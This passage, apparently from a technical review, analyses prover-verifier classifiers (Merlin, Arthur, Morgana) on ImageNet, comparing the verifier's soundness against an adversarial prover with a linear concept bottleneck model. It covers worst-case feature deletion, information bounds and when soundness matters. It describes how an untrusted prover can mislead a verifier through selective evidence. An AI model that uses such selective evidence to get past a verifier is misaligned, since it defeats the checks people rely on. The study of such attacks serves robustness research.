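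Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, used the same reasoning for two classes. In the worst case, their attacker deletes the K features that contribute most to the right answer. Showing a head 32 of 10,000 concepts is the same as deleting the other 9,968. They also built this attacker into training, which remains a convex problem, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. They tested this on data with 20 features, one far more informative than the rest, and deleted that feature from more and more test examples. An ordinary linear classifier's error rose, while the error of the classifier trained against deletion stayed roughly constant.

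For the linear CBM on ImageNet, the calculation would probably give a low figure. SpLiCE scores are never negative and most are zero, so an attacker can fill a mask with zeros and effectively leave the head with a single concept. Ignoring the constants, the head is safe on an image only if the true class has the highest weight on every concept present. That will be rare with 1,000 classes and perhaps ten or twenty concepts present. For example, given only "fur", the head will predict some animal, usually the wrong one.

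But this compares a head that must always answer with a verifier that may abstain. A linear head can also abstain if it answers only when its highest sum exceeds the next by some margin τ. With a margin of 1, the head would abstain on both misleading selections from the cardinal, but red feathers alone would still give "cardinal", by 4.5 points. The calculation still gives a guaranteed minimum for soundness under this rule. If no wrong class can lead the true one by τ, no selection from that image can produce a wrong answer, and the share of such images is the minimum. A larger τ raises that minimum but also makes the head abstain more often in normal use.

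Nobody knows how this simple alternative would do on ImageNet. Turan and colleagues say that purely linear models did consistently worse in preliminary experiments with provers and verifiers, but they give no figures. The claim that the linear CBM is much easier to mislead is plausible if the head must answer, but no one has tested it for a head that may abstain.

### A soundness of 99.94% against one adversary

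The verifier's soundness is harder to establish when Arthur is nonlinear, because each concept's effect on the output depends on the other concepts selected. Sorting the concepts no longer finds the worst case, and there are too many sets of 32 concepts out of 10,000 to try them all. Turan and colleagues therefore report how well Arthur resists the Morgana they trained, and they state that the figure holds only for that kind of adversary.

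Their two ImageNet figures show that the difference could be large. A perfect Morgana could copy Merlin, and Arthur fails to give the right class on 32.96% of Merlin's selections. For the true soundness to be 99.94%, Arthur would have to answer "don't know" in almost all of these failures, or on 32.90% of all images. Turan and colleagues do not report how often Arthur gives that answer. If Arthur never gave it on Merlin's selections, the true soundness would be at most 67.04%.

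Frequent abstention would be surprising because Merlin's part of the loss doesn't reward it. More likely, Morgana misses many selections that would fool Arthur, including some that Merlin finds by accident. This evidence doesn't support the claim that almost no selection can mislead Arthur.

This Morgana reads only the concept scores, so she has to guess which class to avoid. If she guesses wrong, she may steer Arthur towards the right answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* avoids this problem in a game about written solutions by giving the dishonest player the correct answer.

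A trained Morgana is also handicapped because it must generalize to new images. Wäldchen and colleagues tested a Morgana that searched each test image of handwritten digits directly, while Merlin was still a trained network. Their guaranteed minimum for precision fell, which they attributed to Morgana's advantage. A similar search on ImageNet could start from Merlin's selection, swap one concept at a time, and use the true label throughout. It would not find every misleading selection, but it would give a more believable number.

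So the linear head has an unexpected advantage in an audit. Its soundness may well be worse than the verifier's, but an auditor can calculate it exactly, or at least establish a lower bound. For the verifier, an auditor can only search for failures and report an upper bound on its soundness.

### The information bound says nothing on ImageNet

The lower bound on the information in Merlin's selections is empty on ImageNet. It applies to one class at a time, and a label such as "crate" or "not crate" carries very little information to begin with:

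$$H_b(0.001) = -0.001 \log_2 0.001 - 0.999 \log_2 0.999 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

The bound is this amount minus H_b of the guaranteed precision, which must therefore exceed 0.999. For a class with the average completeness of 67.04%, the guaranteed precision is at most 0.6704 even with perfect soundness, and the result is

$$0.011 - H_b(0.6704) \approx 0.011 - 0.915 = -0.90 \text{ bits}$$

Information cannot be negative, so this guarantees nothing. An unusually easy class would not help much, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, and getting all 50 right shows only that the error is probably below about 6%. Showing an error below 0.1% would take around 3,000 images of that class without a mistake.

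The concepts could still be informative even though the guarantee is empty. Arthur picks the right class out of 1,000 about two times in three, and by Fano's inequality, answers that accurate must carry at least 5.7 of the roughly 10 bits needed to identify a class. But this figure would be the same if the information came from Merlin's choice of concepts instead of the concepts themselves, and the guarantee was supposed to distinguish those two cases.

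### When soundness should decide

Soundness matters most when someone with an interest in the answer chooses the evidence. Suppose an insurer classifies each claim from ten findings that the claimant picks from a long medical record, and checks that each finding is genuine. The claimant cannot invent findings but can still leave out inconvenient ones, as Morgana does. *Neural Interactive Proofs* studies the general problem of how a trusted verifier with limited computing power can work with powerful but untrusted provers.

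The ImageNet experiment has no such party. Once CLIP has scored an image, the system's owner can run Merlin, a small network, as easily as Arthur. If an outsider supplied both the scores and the selection, soundness would offer no protection, because Morgana never falsifies a score.

Soundness still matters when the developer controls everything, because Merlin might reveal the label through its choice of concepts. But the linear CBM has no Merlin. SpLiCE picks concepts using only the image and the vocabulary and never learns from class labels, so it cannot develop a code with the head. SpLiCE's concept scores can still carry label information that the concept names do not express, but so can the verifier's. In this respect, soundness mostly fixes a weakness that the verifier's design introduces.

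Audits are a better case, especially with few features. The census data that Wäldchen and colleagues used have 14 attributes, so there are only 3,432 ways to select seven, and an auditor could try all of them for every person. If the model were accurate and sound under this test, a regulator could treat the selected attributes as a real basis for the model's decisions.

A system that passes doubtful cases to a person needs a classifier that can abstain. Soundness is only indirectly relevant to such a system. The operator needs to know how often Arthur abstains on ordinary images and how often it is correct when it does classify them. Turan and colleagues report neither figure for ImageNet.

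A rough calculation shows how common misleading selections would have to be before the verifier is the better choice. Let q be the share of inputs where an adversary picks the concepts, and let S_V and S_L be the soundness of the verifier and the linear CBM. If all errors cost the same, the verifier makes fewer of them when

$$q\,(S_V - S_L) > (1 - q) \times 0.0155$$

The left side is what the verifier gains on manipulated inputs, and the right side is what it loses on the others. The results depend heavily on figures that nobody has measured:

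| Verifier's soundness | Linear CBM's soundness | Verifier is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99.94% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 99.94% | 50% | 3.0% |
| 99.94% | 90% | 13% |
| 67% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 67% | 67% or more | never |

If adversaries choose the evidence for one input in twenty and the linear CBM is easy to fool, the verifier is clearly better, even if its true soundness is far below 99.94%. If adversaries never choose the evidence (q = 0), the verifier is worse because it makes more errors and its soundness has no benefit.

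In ordinary uses, such as sorting a photo archive, nobody selects evidence to deceive, so the choice of model should depend only on accuracy. This holds even if some features go missing by accident. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features (2014)* compared average-case training with Globerson and Roweis's worst-case training on handwritten digits with randomly deleted pixels. With one common loss function, average-case training did better at every level of deletion.

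Judging by the ImageNet figures, the linear CBM is the better choice for a user who wants short explanations and faces no adversary, though that user could instead give the verifier 64 concepts and accept longer lists. For a user who needs neither explanations nor protection from an adversary, the better choice is Arthur with all 10,000 concepts or the ResNet-50 with its newer weights.
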